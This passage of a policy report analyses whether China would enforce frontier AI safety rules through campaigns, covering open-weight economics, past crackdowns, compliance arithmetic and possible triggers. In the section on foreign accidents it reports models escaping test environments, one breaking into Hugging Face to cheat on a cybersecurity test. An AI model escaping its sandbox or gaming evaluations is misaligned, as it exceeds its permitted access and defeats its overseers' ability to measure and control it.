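Even with skilled testers and well-written thresholds, a campaign would have to compete with the government's other goals for AI. Chinese leaders want AI to raise growth and want foreigners to build on Chinese models. A campaign that delayed releases would hinder both. Sceptics expect that officials would relax enforcement once the harm to these goals became obvious, probably without announcing it.

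### What Beijing would give up

Publishing weights has worked well for China. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, cites a count in which the number of Chinese open models rose from 32 in 2022 to 337 in 2025. In August 2025, Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. By the end of that year, developers had uploaded more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen. Airbnb uses Qwen for customer service, and Singapore's national AI programme has built a model on it.

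The benefits to China are partly commercial. Webster suggests that people who build on Qwen may later buy Chinese cloud services, and that open releases help start-ups attract investors and staff. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, compares the strategy to Huawei's in telecoms, with Chinese companies giving the weights away, selling the technology around them and profiting from the customer's dependence. Some Chinese scholars also hope for political influence. The Jamestown Foundation quotes the law professor Zhang Huibin, who expects countries that adopt China's open models to accept its technical standards too. Downloads measure these benefits only loosely, since a company can use Qwen for years without paying Alibaba anything.

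Openness also helps Chinese developers compete with richer American ones. According to Luong, four US technology companies spent at least $350 billion on AI infrastructure and other capital projects in 2025, while China's main cloud providers spent less than $40 billion (another estimate for China is $98 billion). DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5% of America's computing power. When a Chinese model's weights are public, developers around the world can improve it at their own expense, and Chinese chipmakers can tune their hardware to it. Kendra Schaefer, head of technology policy research at the consultancy Trivium China, said in July 2026 that permanently banning the export of open models would mean "ceding the most momentum China has ever gained".

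The main domestic growth programme is "AI Plus", which the State Council set out in *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025). The State Council wants more than 70% of the relevant market to be using smart devices and AI agents by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030, when the "intelligent economy" is supposed to be a major source of growth. It also supports open-source communities and encourages universities to give course credit for open-source work.

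A frontier safety rule that covered only the few most capable models need not interfere much with these targets. A factory can spot faulty parts with a small, cheap model, and Luong expects small models to do most industrial work. The danger for AI Plus is that local officials under pressure would apply the rule too broadly and delay ordinary products as well.

Local governments have their own money at stake. Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered to cut cloud providers' power bills by up to half, although data centres in these regions were running at only 20% to 30% of capacity. The governments of Beijing, Guangdong and Hangzhou have each invested millions in open-source AI. Hangzhou's officials would have to inspect Alibaba and DeepSeek, which are both based there, while the city funds the kind of model those companies release.

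National safety guidance does not settle which goal takes priority. In Framework 3.0, TC260 calls innovation the "first priority", but the same sentence gives development and security equal weight and makes preventing risk both the starting point and the final aim. An official could quote that sentence to support almost any decision. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar interviewed in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), recommends a "dynamic balance", in which safeguards tighten when risk rises and relax when it falls. This is sensible if somebody can measure the risk, but otherwise officials will probably adjust safeguards to something they can measure, such as economic growth.

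### Two crackdowns that gave way to growth

The crackdown on internet platforms began in November 2020, when regulators stopped Ant's share offering. The law scholar Angela Huyue Zhang told the HKU Bulletin (2022) that China had gone from a lax approach to an aggressive one "in a few short months". In April 2021 the competition regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, and in July the CAC acted against Didi. By the spring of 2022, Chinese internet companies had lost more than a trillion dollars in market value and were laying off staff, and Shanghai was in lockdown. On 16 March, a meeting chaired by Vice-Premier Liu He sought to calm the markets and called on regulators to finish with the large platforms as soon as possible. On 29 April the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making body, promised to complete the campaign, return to routine supervision and support the platforms, with the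 stated aim of stabilising the economy and meeting the year's targets. The CAC still fined Didi 8 billion yuan that July, but in December the leadership's annual economic conference asked platforms to lead development, create jobs and compete abroad.

The energy curbs of 2021 collapsed much faster. Beijing gave each province targets for total energy use and for energy use per unit of output, known as energy intensity. In August the state planning agency issued red warnings to nine provinces where energy intensity had risen, including Guangdong and Jiangsu, and local officials ordered factories to cut production. A coal shortage made matters worse. By late September, homes in the north-east were losing power and factory activity across the country was shrinking. On 8 October the State Council told local governments to correct blanket shutdowns and "campaign-style" carbon cutting, to secure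 power for households and keep the economy stable. It also let coal-fired electricity prices rise by up to 20%. In December the leadership decided to exclude new renewable energy, and fuel used as a raw material, from the caps on total energy use. The following March, the government said it would assess energy intensity over the whole five-year plan, with some flexibility.

The platform campaign lasted about 18 months, while China relaxed the energy curbs within weeks of the blackouts. This is probably because the blackouts immediately hurt millions of households, whereas the platform crackdown first hurt shareholders and only later put many people out of work. A frontier AI campaign would be more like the platform crackdown, because a delay to Moonshot's next model wouldn't immediately hurt households. A determined leadership could probably keep up the pressure for a year or more. That is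 much longer than the CAC's four-month AI campaign, but a leading developer may release several generations of models in 18 months.

The platform crackdown also left lasting rules. Laws on data security and personal information took effect in 2021, and rules on recommendation algorithms followed in March 2022, just before the Politburo changed course. The algorithm rules created the filing that generative AI services now have to complete. The crackdown thus helped build the system that the CAC would use to enforce frontier safety rules, even though the leadership later decided it was doing too much damage. The energy curbs, by contrast, ended with looser targets.

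### How officials learn to ease off

Angela Huyue Zhang's *Agility Over Stability* (2022) traces such swings to how power works in China. A few top leaders make the big decisions, but they are chronically short of information. Regulators below them enforce a new priority with their own interests in mind, companies rarely resist openly, and the public has to complain loudly to be heard. The leaders can therefore take a long time to find out that a policy has gone too far, and may then reverse it abruptly.

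In frontier AI, most of the complaints would be against the campaign. If it held up a release, a rival would overtake the developer within weeks, and the developer's executives would know which officials to complain to. A local government that had subsidised the company would probably support its complaint. Nobody would complain to Beijing that a laboratory had skipped a virology test, because hardly anyone would know. Nor would anyone see a disaster that the campaign had prevented, so the leaders would hear a great deal about the harm it did to companies and almost nothing about its benefits.

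Growth targets add pressure every year. The leadership reviews the economy each December and usually announces a growth target in March, which local Party leaders must then help meet. These leaders also oversee the cyberspace offices in their areas. If a frontier campaign began in spring, as the CAC's AI campaigns did, its results would be a few months old when the December meeting set the next year's priorities, and local leaders would have little reason to keep asking about them.

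Enforcement could weaken without Beijing cancelling the campaign, because local officials look for hints in speeches and newspapers, and the hints often conflict. Zuo's *Support or regulate?* describes a time when the People's Daily and Premier Li Qiang both backed the platform economy while regulators were tightening the rules on algorithms. Xi's speech in July 2026 also sent a mixed message, comparing AI to a galloping steed that should run "both fast and steady". An official who hears both messages can keep every safety rule in force but inspect less often. Developers would notice, as did the Bitcoin miners who resumed work after the 2021 crackdown.

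These precedents show that Beijing eases campaigns when growth suffers, but they are weak evidence of what it would do if it believed that a model could help someone start a pandemic. In 2021 and 2022 officials were weighing growth against market power, data security and carbon emissions, none of which threatened to kill large numbers of people within weeks. China kept its zero-Covid controls until December 2022, long after their economic costs were obvious, so the leadership can accept heavy losses when it takes a danger seriously enough, though it does not yet take frontier AI that seriously.

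### When security is also an industrial goal

Safety and industrial policy may also conflict less often than the sceptics assume. In Trivium China's *Regulating open source* (2026), Schaefer reads Xi's speech as a sign that Beijing cares more about AI's long-term development than about being first to build the most advanced model. On this view, leaders would accept slower releases to preserve stability. Her best evidence is Beijing's policy on Nvidia chips. When Washington allowed exports, Chinese AI companies wanted as many chips as they could get, but the government held back purchases to encourage domestic production, accepting short-term harm to its own developers.

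Still, Beijing restricted the chips to strengthen the Chinese chip industry, and customers for Huawei were part of the benefit. Testing AI models for biological-weapons risks doesn't create a new industry, apart from some work for testing companies.

The planned export controls combine security and industrial motives more closely. Analysts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) call the changes necessary both to protect national security and to stop core technology from leaving the country. The ministries that promote industry therefore have their own reason to keep the controls. But wanting to keep technology in the country gives them no reason to worry about dangerous models that stay inside China.

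Campaigns can even be part of growth policy. Caixin Global's *To save its economy, China must put an end to self-defeating competition* (2026) describes a campaign against ruinous competition between online platforms. The authorities have been testing the campaign on hotels and restaurants since October 2025, using a list of 49 prohibited practices. A new slowdown would probably strengthen it, because its supporters blame such competition for damaging the economy. Supporters of frontier safety would need a similar argument. They could plausibly argue that a disaster involving one Chinese model could destroy foreign trust in all Chinese models.

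Schaefer makes part of that argument herself. She expects other governments to blame China for being irresponsible if attackers abroad used a Chinese open model. The more people use Chinese models, the more Beijing would have to lose from such an incident. *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (The Wire China, 2026) adds that without reliable tests, officials will sometimes clear a dangerous model, and its weights will then spread around the world. In *China weighs open-weight AI's security risks against national tech innovation strategy* (Shen, 2026), the researcher Mark Witzke suggests that China may come to see its best models as too dangerous to publish, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

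Keeping weights private may also do less harm than the national figures indicate, since some developers are already inclined to do it. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed. Jamestown reports a dispute inside Alibaba in January 2026, in which engineers wanted to publish full weights while managers cared more about API revenue. *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*, published in The Strategist, reports a similar split at Moonshot, where technicians said that the researchers preferred open models and the marketing team preferred the income from closed ones.

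Foreign policy could make Beijing either more or less willing to restrict Chinese models. According to Semafor's *Chinese open-weight models reignite AI safety debate*, Washington has threatened sanctions against Chinese AI companies and Beijing has promised to retaliate. If American customers stopped using Chinese models, Beijing would lose less by restricting them. But it might also become more eager to win users elsewhere, especially in poorer countries, where cheap models that people can run themselves are attractive.

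Beijing could also make approvals too slow. Schaefer expects the commerce ministry to delay model releases badly if it has to approve each one, as it delayed licences for rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics. When the CAC began reviewing exports of data, approvals were backed up for about two and a half years. Officials had orders to let only safe data leave the country, but no clear definition of "safe", and nobody wanted to take the blame for approving the wrong transfer. If the same happened with dangerous-capability tests, releases could stop for a while. That would give every developer in China a good reason to lobby against the tests, even if it looked like strict safety enforcement.

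### Which rules are cheap enough to last

Of the five kinds of frontier safety rule, those that protect weights from theft fit industrial policy best. Companies already want to keep trade secrets from rivals, and officials want to keep valuable technology in China. The main burdens are expense and the inconvenience to researchers, who can no longer copy a model whenever they like. If a developer intends to publish its weights, protection matters only until release day, but it is still important in the weeks before then if testers are deciding whether to allow the release.

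Incident reporting also costs little money, though it can embarrass a company. Z.ai and MiniMax are listed in Hong Kong, and a report that one of their models had helped an attacker could lower that company's share price. Confidential reporting would reduce this problem and suit officials who don't want to alarm the public.

Developers can afford testing before release if it is quick. Schaefer guesses that Beijing will let developers offer a new model online immediately but release its weights only after it has passed a security assessment or obtained a licence. Developers could then earn money during the tests, as Z.ai apparently did during its two-week delay with GLM-5.3. A six-month wait would cost them far more at present, but Schaefer thinks long tests could become much less costly within a year and a half if most businesses settle on a model that is good enough and keep it for years.

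Limits on publishing weights vary most in economic cost. A permanent ban on all open releases would sacrifice most of the gains that Luong and Webster describe, so it would probably not survive a bad year for the economy, though a narrower ban might. Huang Li, a Chinese scholar cited by Jamestown, proposes a "negative list" that would bar developers from publishing weights that people could use to work out how to make components of biological or chemical weapons, or to find system vulnerabilities. The weapons restriction might affect only a few models for now, but the vulnerabilities restriction would affect almost every leading coding model, including GLM-5.3, and would therefore meet much more resistance.

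Limits on training or internal use are the least likely to last. Chinese developers already have less computing power than their American rivals, and a cap or a pause would widen the gap unless the Americans accepted one too. Using AI to build better AI is also one of the few ways a company short of chips might catch up. China's leaders could order a pause after a serious accident, but they would come under pressure to lift it as soon as an American company announced a better model.

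The rules that cost industry least are also among the hardest to check. Security for model weights, for example, could decay once inspections stopped. A ban on open weights is easy to check, but many people would want it lifted. The best compromise looks like a short, compulsory delay before weights are published, which testers could extend. A delay is as easy to check as a ban, and the people responsible for growth are unlikely to worry about losing two to four weeks of downloads.

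### Why duration matters: an invented year of releases

Suppose Chinese developers publish the weights of 12 frontier models in a year, and a rule requires each model to pass a dangerous-capability test first. Four are released during a campaign, and each has a 90% chance of complying. The other eight are released after the campaign, when the chance falls to 60%. These numbers are invented.

Average compliance over the year is 70%:

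(4 × 0.9 + 8 × 0.6) / 12 = 0.7

For many rules, that would be a respectable result. If the releases are independent of one another, however, the chance that none of the 12 breaks the rule is only about 1%:

0.9^4 × 0.6^8 ≈ 0.011

Making the campaign stricter hardly helps, because most of the breaches come afterwards:

| Compliance during the campaign (4 releases) | Compliance afterwards (8 releases) | Average | Chance of no breach all year |
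|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 70% | 1% |
| 100% | 60% | 73% | 2% |
| 90% | 90% | 90% | 28% |
| 99% | 99% | 99% | 89% |

Even if every release during a campaign complied, the chance of a year without violations would rise only from 1% to 2%. It would rise to 28% if each release had a 90% chance of complying, both during the campaign and for the rest of the year. For the chance of a year without violations to get close to 90%, each release would need a 99% chance of complying, whether or not a campaign was under way.

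Assuming that each release complies or fails independently favours the sceptics. Developers watch one another, so if one broke the rule and got away with it, others would probably follow. Breaches would then cluster, and a year without any would be more likely than 1%. In the extreme case, all four releases during the campaign would comply or fail together, and so would all eight afterwards. The chance of a clean year would then be 0.9 × 0.6, or 54%. The true figure is probably between 1% and 54%, but even 54% is well below 89%.

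A breach also won't necessarily cause a catastrophe, since most untested models may be harmless. Suppose one in 20 of the models released in breach of the rule has a dangerous ability that the test would have caught. If these cases are independent too, the chance that at least one such model is released during the year is about 17% under the short campaign and about 0.6% with steady 99% compliance.

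Lapses between campaigns matter more for model weights than for most things Chinese campaigns target. If a platform lets banned posts back in after a campaign, officials can delete most of them in the next one. A factory that switches off its filters in winter does harm, but inspectors can make it switch them on again in spring. For such offences, average compliance over the year is a fairly good guide to how well a rule works. Nobody can recall published weights, so a single lapse in the eight quiet months could undo the benefit of the four strict ones.

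A developer could also wait for the campaign to end. If Moonshot or DeepSeek had a model that might fail the test in June, it could keep selling access through an API and publish the weights in October, when fewer inspectors would be checking. The campaign would record no breach. The four-month delay might still be useful against cyberattacks, because defenders could use the model to find and repair flaws before attackers had the weights. It would help much less against a biological weapon, since nobody can develop, test and distribute a vaccine against an unknown pathogen in four months.

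## What could trigger a frontier safety campaign

Several Chinese leaders spoke publicly about the dangers of AI in 2026, and a bad enough event could lead them to order an enforcement campaign.

### Xi's speech and the security minister's article

When Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, he asked for measures to "forestall loss of control" and for laws, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The translation is from MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI, an American institute that warns of human extinction from AI, compiled the memo to show that China wants to cooperate, so it is a selection of encouraging lines. Even so, Xi's list includes no limit on training or on publishing model weights. The safety rule closest to what he asked for is incident reporting.

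Specialists read the speech differently. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a set of expert comments on the conference, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies notes that this was Xi's first known mention of losing control of AI in particular. In January, he had given a similar warning about future technologies in general. But Arcesati isn't sure that Chinese leaders share the worries of foreign AI safety researchers. "Control" in Chinese policy can mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. In an essay published in the Party's main theory journal the day before the speech, it also included preserving human judgment and power. A distinction between "inherent" and "secondary" risks is the best hint that Xi had faulty models in mind.

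Kendra Schaefer expects more testing of models' abilities before release and stricter rules on what Chinese companies may release, even though Xi also recommitted China to open source. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group was struck by how prominently Xi placed the passage on risk, since safety used to come at the end of leaders' speeches. Lu attributes the change partly to the progress of Chinese models, which makes the danger less remote, and partly to a wish to look like a credible leader abroad.

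These readings are compatible, because Xi could want more testing for reasons largely unrelated to rogue AI. So far, events best fit Arcesati's caution, because the main binding step since the speech has been export registration rather than a testing rule.

In September the Minister of State Security, Chen Yixin, published an article on AI in the CAC's magazine. Martin (2026) reports in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that Chen listed six risks and put the threat to China's political system first. Chen named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking, but did not allege that anyone had used them against China. The other risks were espionage and data leaks, American technology controls, algorithmic decisions in "social governance", and AI in war.

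According to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), Chen's remedies included closer coordination between departments, stronger security reviews, a platform to monitor AI risks, more research into chips and software, and faster lawmaking. Some of these could help a frontier campaign. Officials could collect test results on the platform, and Chen wants the new laws to cover research and development, which today's filing rules leave out. But Chen worries first about political rumours and then about American models, so the minister could easily order something other than dangerous-capability tests.

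The table compares five events that might lead to a campaign. The agencies and rules are inferences from each agency's existing powers.

| Trigger | Likely lead | Rules within reach | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful incident inside China | CAC, with the police | Filing, content safety tests, emergency plans | Closure of a chemical park after an explosion, 2019 |
| Cyberattack on Chinese infrastructure | Ministries of State Security and Public Security | Cybersecurity Law, one-hour incident reports | Suspension of Alibaba Cloud as a security partner, 2021 |
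| AI accident abroad | CAC, with TC260 | Framework 3.0, mandatory standards | Nuclear inspections after Fukushima, 2011 |
| Threat to political control | CAC, with the police | Generative AI measures | Draft AI rules after ChatGPT, 2023 |
| Agreement with the United States | Foreign Ministry to negotiate, CAC or industry ministry to enforce | Probably a new rule | Controls on fentanyl, 2019 |

### Harm inside China

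An incident that killed people could trigger a campaign, because leaders would certainly hear about it, whereas they rarely hear about a skipped test. In March 2019, an explosion at a chemical plant in Xiangshui, Jiangsu province, killed 78 people. About two weeks later, the city government decided to close the whole chemical park. In a milder case involving AI, the CAC made data poisoning a campaign target within six weeks of the undercover television report on it.

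For an AI campaign, investigators would first have to establish that a model had contributed to the incident. If a criminal had taken advice from ByteDance's chatbot Doubao, the company's logs would probably show it. If the criminal had run a downloaded model on a private computer, the police might find only the chemicals, and the campaign that followed would target chemicals rather than AI.

If the investigators did identify a model, the CAC could suspend the service that same day and order every other provider to test for the same failure. This would be real safety testing, but probably narrow. After a poisoning, officials would have providers test whether their models help with poisons, and a model that was good at attacking power grids could pass.

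A campaign might not require actual harm. Webster thinks leaders' imaginations might be captured by a proof of concept in which researchers showed that a language model could help develop a new pathogen. China has reacted quickly and severely to a laboratory scandal before, though only after gene-edited babies had been born. Journalists revealed in November 2018 that the scientist He Jiankui had created them. The science ministry ordered a halt within days, a court later sent He to prison, and the legislature made such experiments a crime.

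How far a demonstration would move Beijing depends on why Chinese leaders seem less worried than Americans about AI-made weapons. Two American specialists disagree about the reason in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a conversation published as the May 2026 summit began. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggests, in what he calls a "half-baked take", that Chinese leaders don't feel besieged by foreign terrorists. Julian Gewirtz, a former White House official, says the Party plans for catastrophe more than any other regime he can think of, and has worried little about these weapons because of its assumptions about what AI can do, which may be changing.

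If Gewirtz is right, one convincing experiment might be enough to trigger a campaign, but if Sheehan is right, it would probably take an attack inside China. A little recent evidence supports Gewirtz. Concordia AI's newsletter reported on 10 September that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and risks from AI in biology.

### A cyberattack on Chinese infrastructure

Chinese officials have given more public attention to this danger than to AI-made weapons. In June, Zhuang Rongwen, the head of the CAC, published an essay on pairing digital growth with protection against risk. Trivium China's *CAC chief sharpens the focus on critical-infrastructure security* (2026) describes the essay as a sharper focus on critical infrastructure. Chen's September warning was about the same infrastructure.

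Webster thinks it entirely possible that cyber risk will push Beijing towards control. A powerful open model could reach China's adversaries and ordinary criminals, and endanger Chinese systems. If attackers used a Chinese model to cause a catastrophe elsewhere, China could face the kind of blame it faced over Covid. But he also sees reasons the reaction might come late. China was already very vulnerable to American sabotage and spying, so a better model changes the kind of threat it faces more than the scale. Attackers also need skill, computing power and a motive, and it isn't obvious that many have all three and lack only the model.

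Jordan Schneider, the host of ChinaTalk, suggests that by the time a Chinese developer matched Mythos, organisations elsewhere might have repaired the flaws it could find, leaving China with the most unprotected systems. That would make an attack on China more likely. Anthropic gave organisations it trusted early access to Mythos so that they could make such repairs, and few Chinese organisations can have been among them.

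Mythos also shows that alarm in Beijing does not necessarily lead to a campaign. Some people who deal with the Chinese bureaucracy told Sheehan that officials were calm, while others said they were shaken. The CAC's campaign notice of 30 April, issued a few weeks after Anthropic announced the model, did list AI-aided network attacks, but nothing public connects the notice to Mythos. In *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives*, Li (2026), writing from a state-backed think tank in Beijing, worried about the concentration of power in a few technology companies. Shen (2026), in *Mutually assured disruption?*, reports that Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Chinese security company 360, called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" that China could not leave in American hands alone, and wanted China to build its own.

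Webster asked in August how officials would react to a Chinese open model as capable as Mythos. Eleven days later Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which came close to that level at finding software flaws, though not at exploiting them. No official is known to have objected. It would probably take real damage to trigger a campaign, since high test scores are evidently not enough.

After a damaging attack, the security ministries would have the strongest claim to lead the response, and they might not look at Chinese developers at all. In October 2025, for example, the Ministry of State Security accused the US National Security Agency of a long intrusion into the centre that keeps China's official time. Its public response was to blame Washington and improve the centre's defences.

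The Alibaba Cloud case is more relevant to developers. In late 2021 the company discovered a severe flaw in Log4j, software used around the world, and told the American foundation that maintains it. The industry ministry suspended Alibaba Cloud as a security partner for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry too. So officials will punish a leading technology company for a reporting failure. But they wanted early knowledge of a flaw in other people's software, which is useful for defence and potentially for spying. A frontier safety rule would require Alibaba to report a dangerous failure in its own model, which would be more embarrassing for the company.

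### An AI accident abroad

A foreign accident has changed Chinese safety enforcement before. In March 2011, five days after the earthquake that caused the Fukushima nuclear disaster in Japan, the State Council suspended approvals for new nuclear plants and ordered inspections of existing ones. Approvals resumed about a year and a half later. But China already had a nuclear regulator with trained inspectors, and it has no equivalent for frontier AI.

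The nearest AI equivalent so far came in July 2026 and did far less damage. According to Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face to cheat on a cybersecurity test. A leading developer had lost control of its models in the same month as Xi's speech, but no known Chinese campaign followed.

Framework 3.0 probably contains the closest thing to an official Chinese response. Its example of models breaking out of a test environment to raise their scores closely matches the Hugging Face case. If TC260 had that case in mind, Chinese experts took about two months to respond to a foreign accident with voluntary guidance, which is fast for a standards committee.

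The accident also made Chinese open models look useful. Hugging Face had trouble investigating the break-in with the leading American models because their safeguards could not distinguish the company's requests from an attacker's. It used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own machines instead. Officials could cite the episode as easily to defend open weights as to restrict them.

Kimi K3, a Chinese model, did something similar in August when it escaped from its British test environment. There is no known public investigation of its developer, Moonshot, or penalty against the company, though officials might have asked it for an explanation privately.

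Politics may also have made these events easier to dismiss. The Straits Times links to a report that the Global Times, a state newspaper, attacked Anthropic's calls to slow AI development as a "Cold War" tactic. Even a sound warning is unlikely to start a campaign in China if it comes from an American company that competes with Chinese ones.

A much worse accident might trigger a campaign. Webster cites Vinh Nguyen, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, who thinks a major incident could cause Beijing to stop the most advanced open releases, but not all of them. But Webster also notes that officials could learn from the American response, require a few specific fixes and let the releases continue. That seems more likely if the accident's cause is clear and Chinese developers can plausibly say that their models work differently.

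### A threat to political control

Chen put political security first, and the Party has moved quickly to protect it before. In 2013 the authorities made people legally liable for false posts that others shared 500 times. In April 2023 the CAC published draft rules for generative AI, less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

But Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will lead Beijing to restrict open models. Reaching large numbers of people in China requires passing several identity checks and using monitored platforms, so officials could probably trace an AI-aided dissident campaign as they would any other. Chinese developers also train some political discipline into the weights. People can modify a downloaded model, but running the most capable ones at full capacity can take millions of dollars' worth of hardware. Webster argues that discontent strong enough to overwhelm the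 police would threaten the Party with or without AI.

This is compatible with Chen's ranking. Chen worried about hostile groups producing rumours cheaply and in bulk, and the CAC can already deal with such rumours through its content campaigns, without restricting frontier models.

In ChinaTalk, Sheehan similarly describes China governing new technology in three phases. The Party first controls the technology's effect on public speech, then uses it for growth, and finally governs its wider effects. He dates the control phase for AI to 2021–2023 and thinks the third phase is just beginning, with rules on human-like chatbots. Gewirtz expects that phase to include something like the crackdown on internet platforms, which also came after years when companies' main obligation was to censor. If they are right, political control may be the most likely trigger for another AI campaign, but the least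 likely to produce one about catastrophic risk. The CAC would lead a political control campaign under the generative AI measures, and inspectors would test what chatbots say about the Party.

### An agreement with the United States

A promise to the United States could give China a reason to enforce safety rules before anything goes wrong. In May 2019, after Xi Jinping made a commitment to Donald Trump, China placed all substances related to the opioid fentanyl under control. Direct shipments of finished fentanyl to the United States fell sharply, although the trade shifted to the chemicals used to make it. In August 2022, China suspended cooperation on drugs because of a dispute over Taiwan. An AI agreement could lead to similarly quick enforcement, which an unrelated dispute could interrupt just as easily.

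The first official US-China talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, achieved little. Carnegie Endowment (2026) says this was because the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted Washington to lift its export controls. Asia Society instead describes the channel as the work of generalists on both sides. Later that year, Xi and President Biden agreed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but that agreement requires nothing of AI companies.

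Trump and Xi revived the subject in 2026, but the two governments have often described the results differently:

| Meeting | Common ground | Beijing's account | Washington's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Further talks on AI | A government-to-government dialogue | Talks on "AI protocols" |
| Washington, September | A channel for AI incidents | Use the dialogue and jointly prevent misuse | The leaders agreed on the term "super intelligence" |
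| Shenzhen, November | No written text on military AI | Keep AI under human control | Humans involved in all military decisions that use AI |

China's foreign ministry announced the dialogue after the May meeting, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The US government issued no matching statement at first. However, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the planned talks one of the meeting's three most important achievements, according to Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

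The September result is firmer because both governments announced it. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they would set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, though the summit produced no major breakthrough. Foreign Minister Wang Yi went further in his briefing, saying that the leaders had agreed to prevent the misuse of AI together, according to The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026). The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Xi urged safeguards during the visit while Trump resisted curbs.

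The gap remained in November, when Euronews ran the headline *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). A day later, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Voice of America noted that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither side has explained how it would work. Even a detailed agreement would constrain armies more than AI companies such as Moonshot or DeepSeek.

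The incident channel is the most likely of these results to affect developers. The Foreign Ministry would have to hear about a problem with a Chinese model from the company before it could warn Washington. If Beijing wanted the channel to work, the CAC could add misbehaviour by models to the incident-reporting measures and use a campaign to make the ten or so frontier developers set up reporting systems. The two governments would need to agree on what counts as an AI incident, and no public definition seems to exist.

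Mistrust could easily prevent a U.S.-China agreement that would trigger a campaign. McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, predicts that Beijing will not negotiate in good faith and recommends a narrow dialogue combined with tighter export controls. *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, from Geopolitechs, reports equal suspicion among some Chinese observers, who ask why the United States doesn't regulate its own companies first and believe that it tries to keep others from obtaining strategic technologies it already has. Kimmel, in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, recalls that earlier talks turned into exchanges of grievances. Sheehan has very low expectations of a grand bargain and would rather have specialists compare how they test models, partly because Chinese developers' tests for frontier risks are far behind American ones. Such talks would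 not trigger a campaign, but they could give China better testers for a campaign triggered by something else.

### Secrecy instead of safety tests

An alarming event might lead to a campaign that does little for safety. Chinese officials responded to Mythos partly by worrying about China's own technology. The American think tank FDD (2026) links the commerce ministry's summer talks with developers to growing concern over what Chinese models can do in cyberspace. The ideas discussed ranged from simple licences for weaker models to extensive control and monitoring of stronger ones, but by October they had turned into a proposal about exports.

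These measures could reduce some catastrophic risks by accident. If fear of leaks made Moonshot tighten security around the weights of its next model, criminals would find them harder to steal. If the commerce ministry refused to let a company publish weights, nobody could download them and remove the model's safeguards. But officials would still not know whether either model could help someone make a weapon.

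Secrecy could also make testing harder. British and American researchers learned about Kimi K3's weaknesses because they had access to the model. In the summer, officials discussed making it a national security offence to leak AI technology. If they did, an engineer who wanted to warn an outside expert about a failed test would hesitate. Z.ai could decide that publishing GLM-5.3's hacking scores was a mistake, since high scores might bring its next model under export controls.

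Beijing's response might depend on how the security ministries described the event. Suppose attackers used a downloaded Chinese model to help shut down a Chinese port. If officials treated this as a failure of the model's safeguards, they would have reason to order tests at every developer. If they treated it as a foreign attack, they might strengthen the port's defences, restrict foreign AI products and fund a Chinese counterpart to Mythos. Chen's article contains more support for the second response, including a complaint that careless Chinese users feed sensitive data into foreign AI services.

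Existing rules would also matter, because a campaign ordered within days of a disaster would have to rely on them. After Fukushima, inspectors could start from existing nuclear safety standards. If an AI disaster happened tomorrow, the commerce ministry could start from its export registration, but TC260 would have only voluntary guidance.

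## Two earlier Chinese crackdowns that outsiders could measure

Outsiders usually learn how a Chinese campaign went from the officials who ran it, as with the CAC's tallies of deleted posts. But they had their own data on two crackdowns unrelated to AI: the 2021 ban on Bitcoin mining and the effort, from 2018, to stop factories from secretly making CFC-11, a gas that destroys the ozone layer.

### The ban on Bitcoin mining

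Bitcoin miners run machines that guess numbers. Whoever finds a winning number adds the next "block" to Bitcoin's public record of transactions and earns new bitcoins. A miner's chance of winning depends on its share of the world's mining computing power, which the industry measures in exahashes per second (EH/s). One EH/s is a billion billion guesses per second.

China's share of the world's bitcoin mining power was shrinking well before the ban. It fell from 75.5% in September 2019 to 46% in April 2021 (Rauchs 2021, *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus*). Comparing 2019 with 2022 therefore overstates the ban's effect.

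On 21 May 2021 the State Council's financial stability committee, chaired by Vice-Premier Liu He, announced a crackdown on Bitcoin mining and trading. The main mining provinces followed within weeks. In mid-June, Sichuan gave power companies two days to cut off 26 suspected mines. In September the state planning agency and other ministries barred new mining projects and ordered existing ones to wind down. Beijing's stated reasons were financial stability and saving energy, according to a Reuters report carried by GulfBase (2025).

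The first effect was certainly real. Observers can work out the network's total computing power without asking any miner, because it determines how quickly new blocks appear. The network sets the difficulty of the guessing so that a block arrives about every ten minutes, and resets it roughly every two weeks. If 38% of the machines stop, the rest need about 16 minutes per block until the next reset:

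10 / (1 − 0.38) ≈ 16

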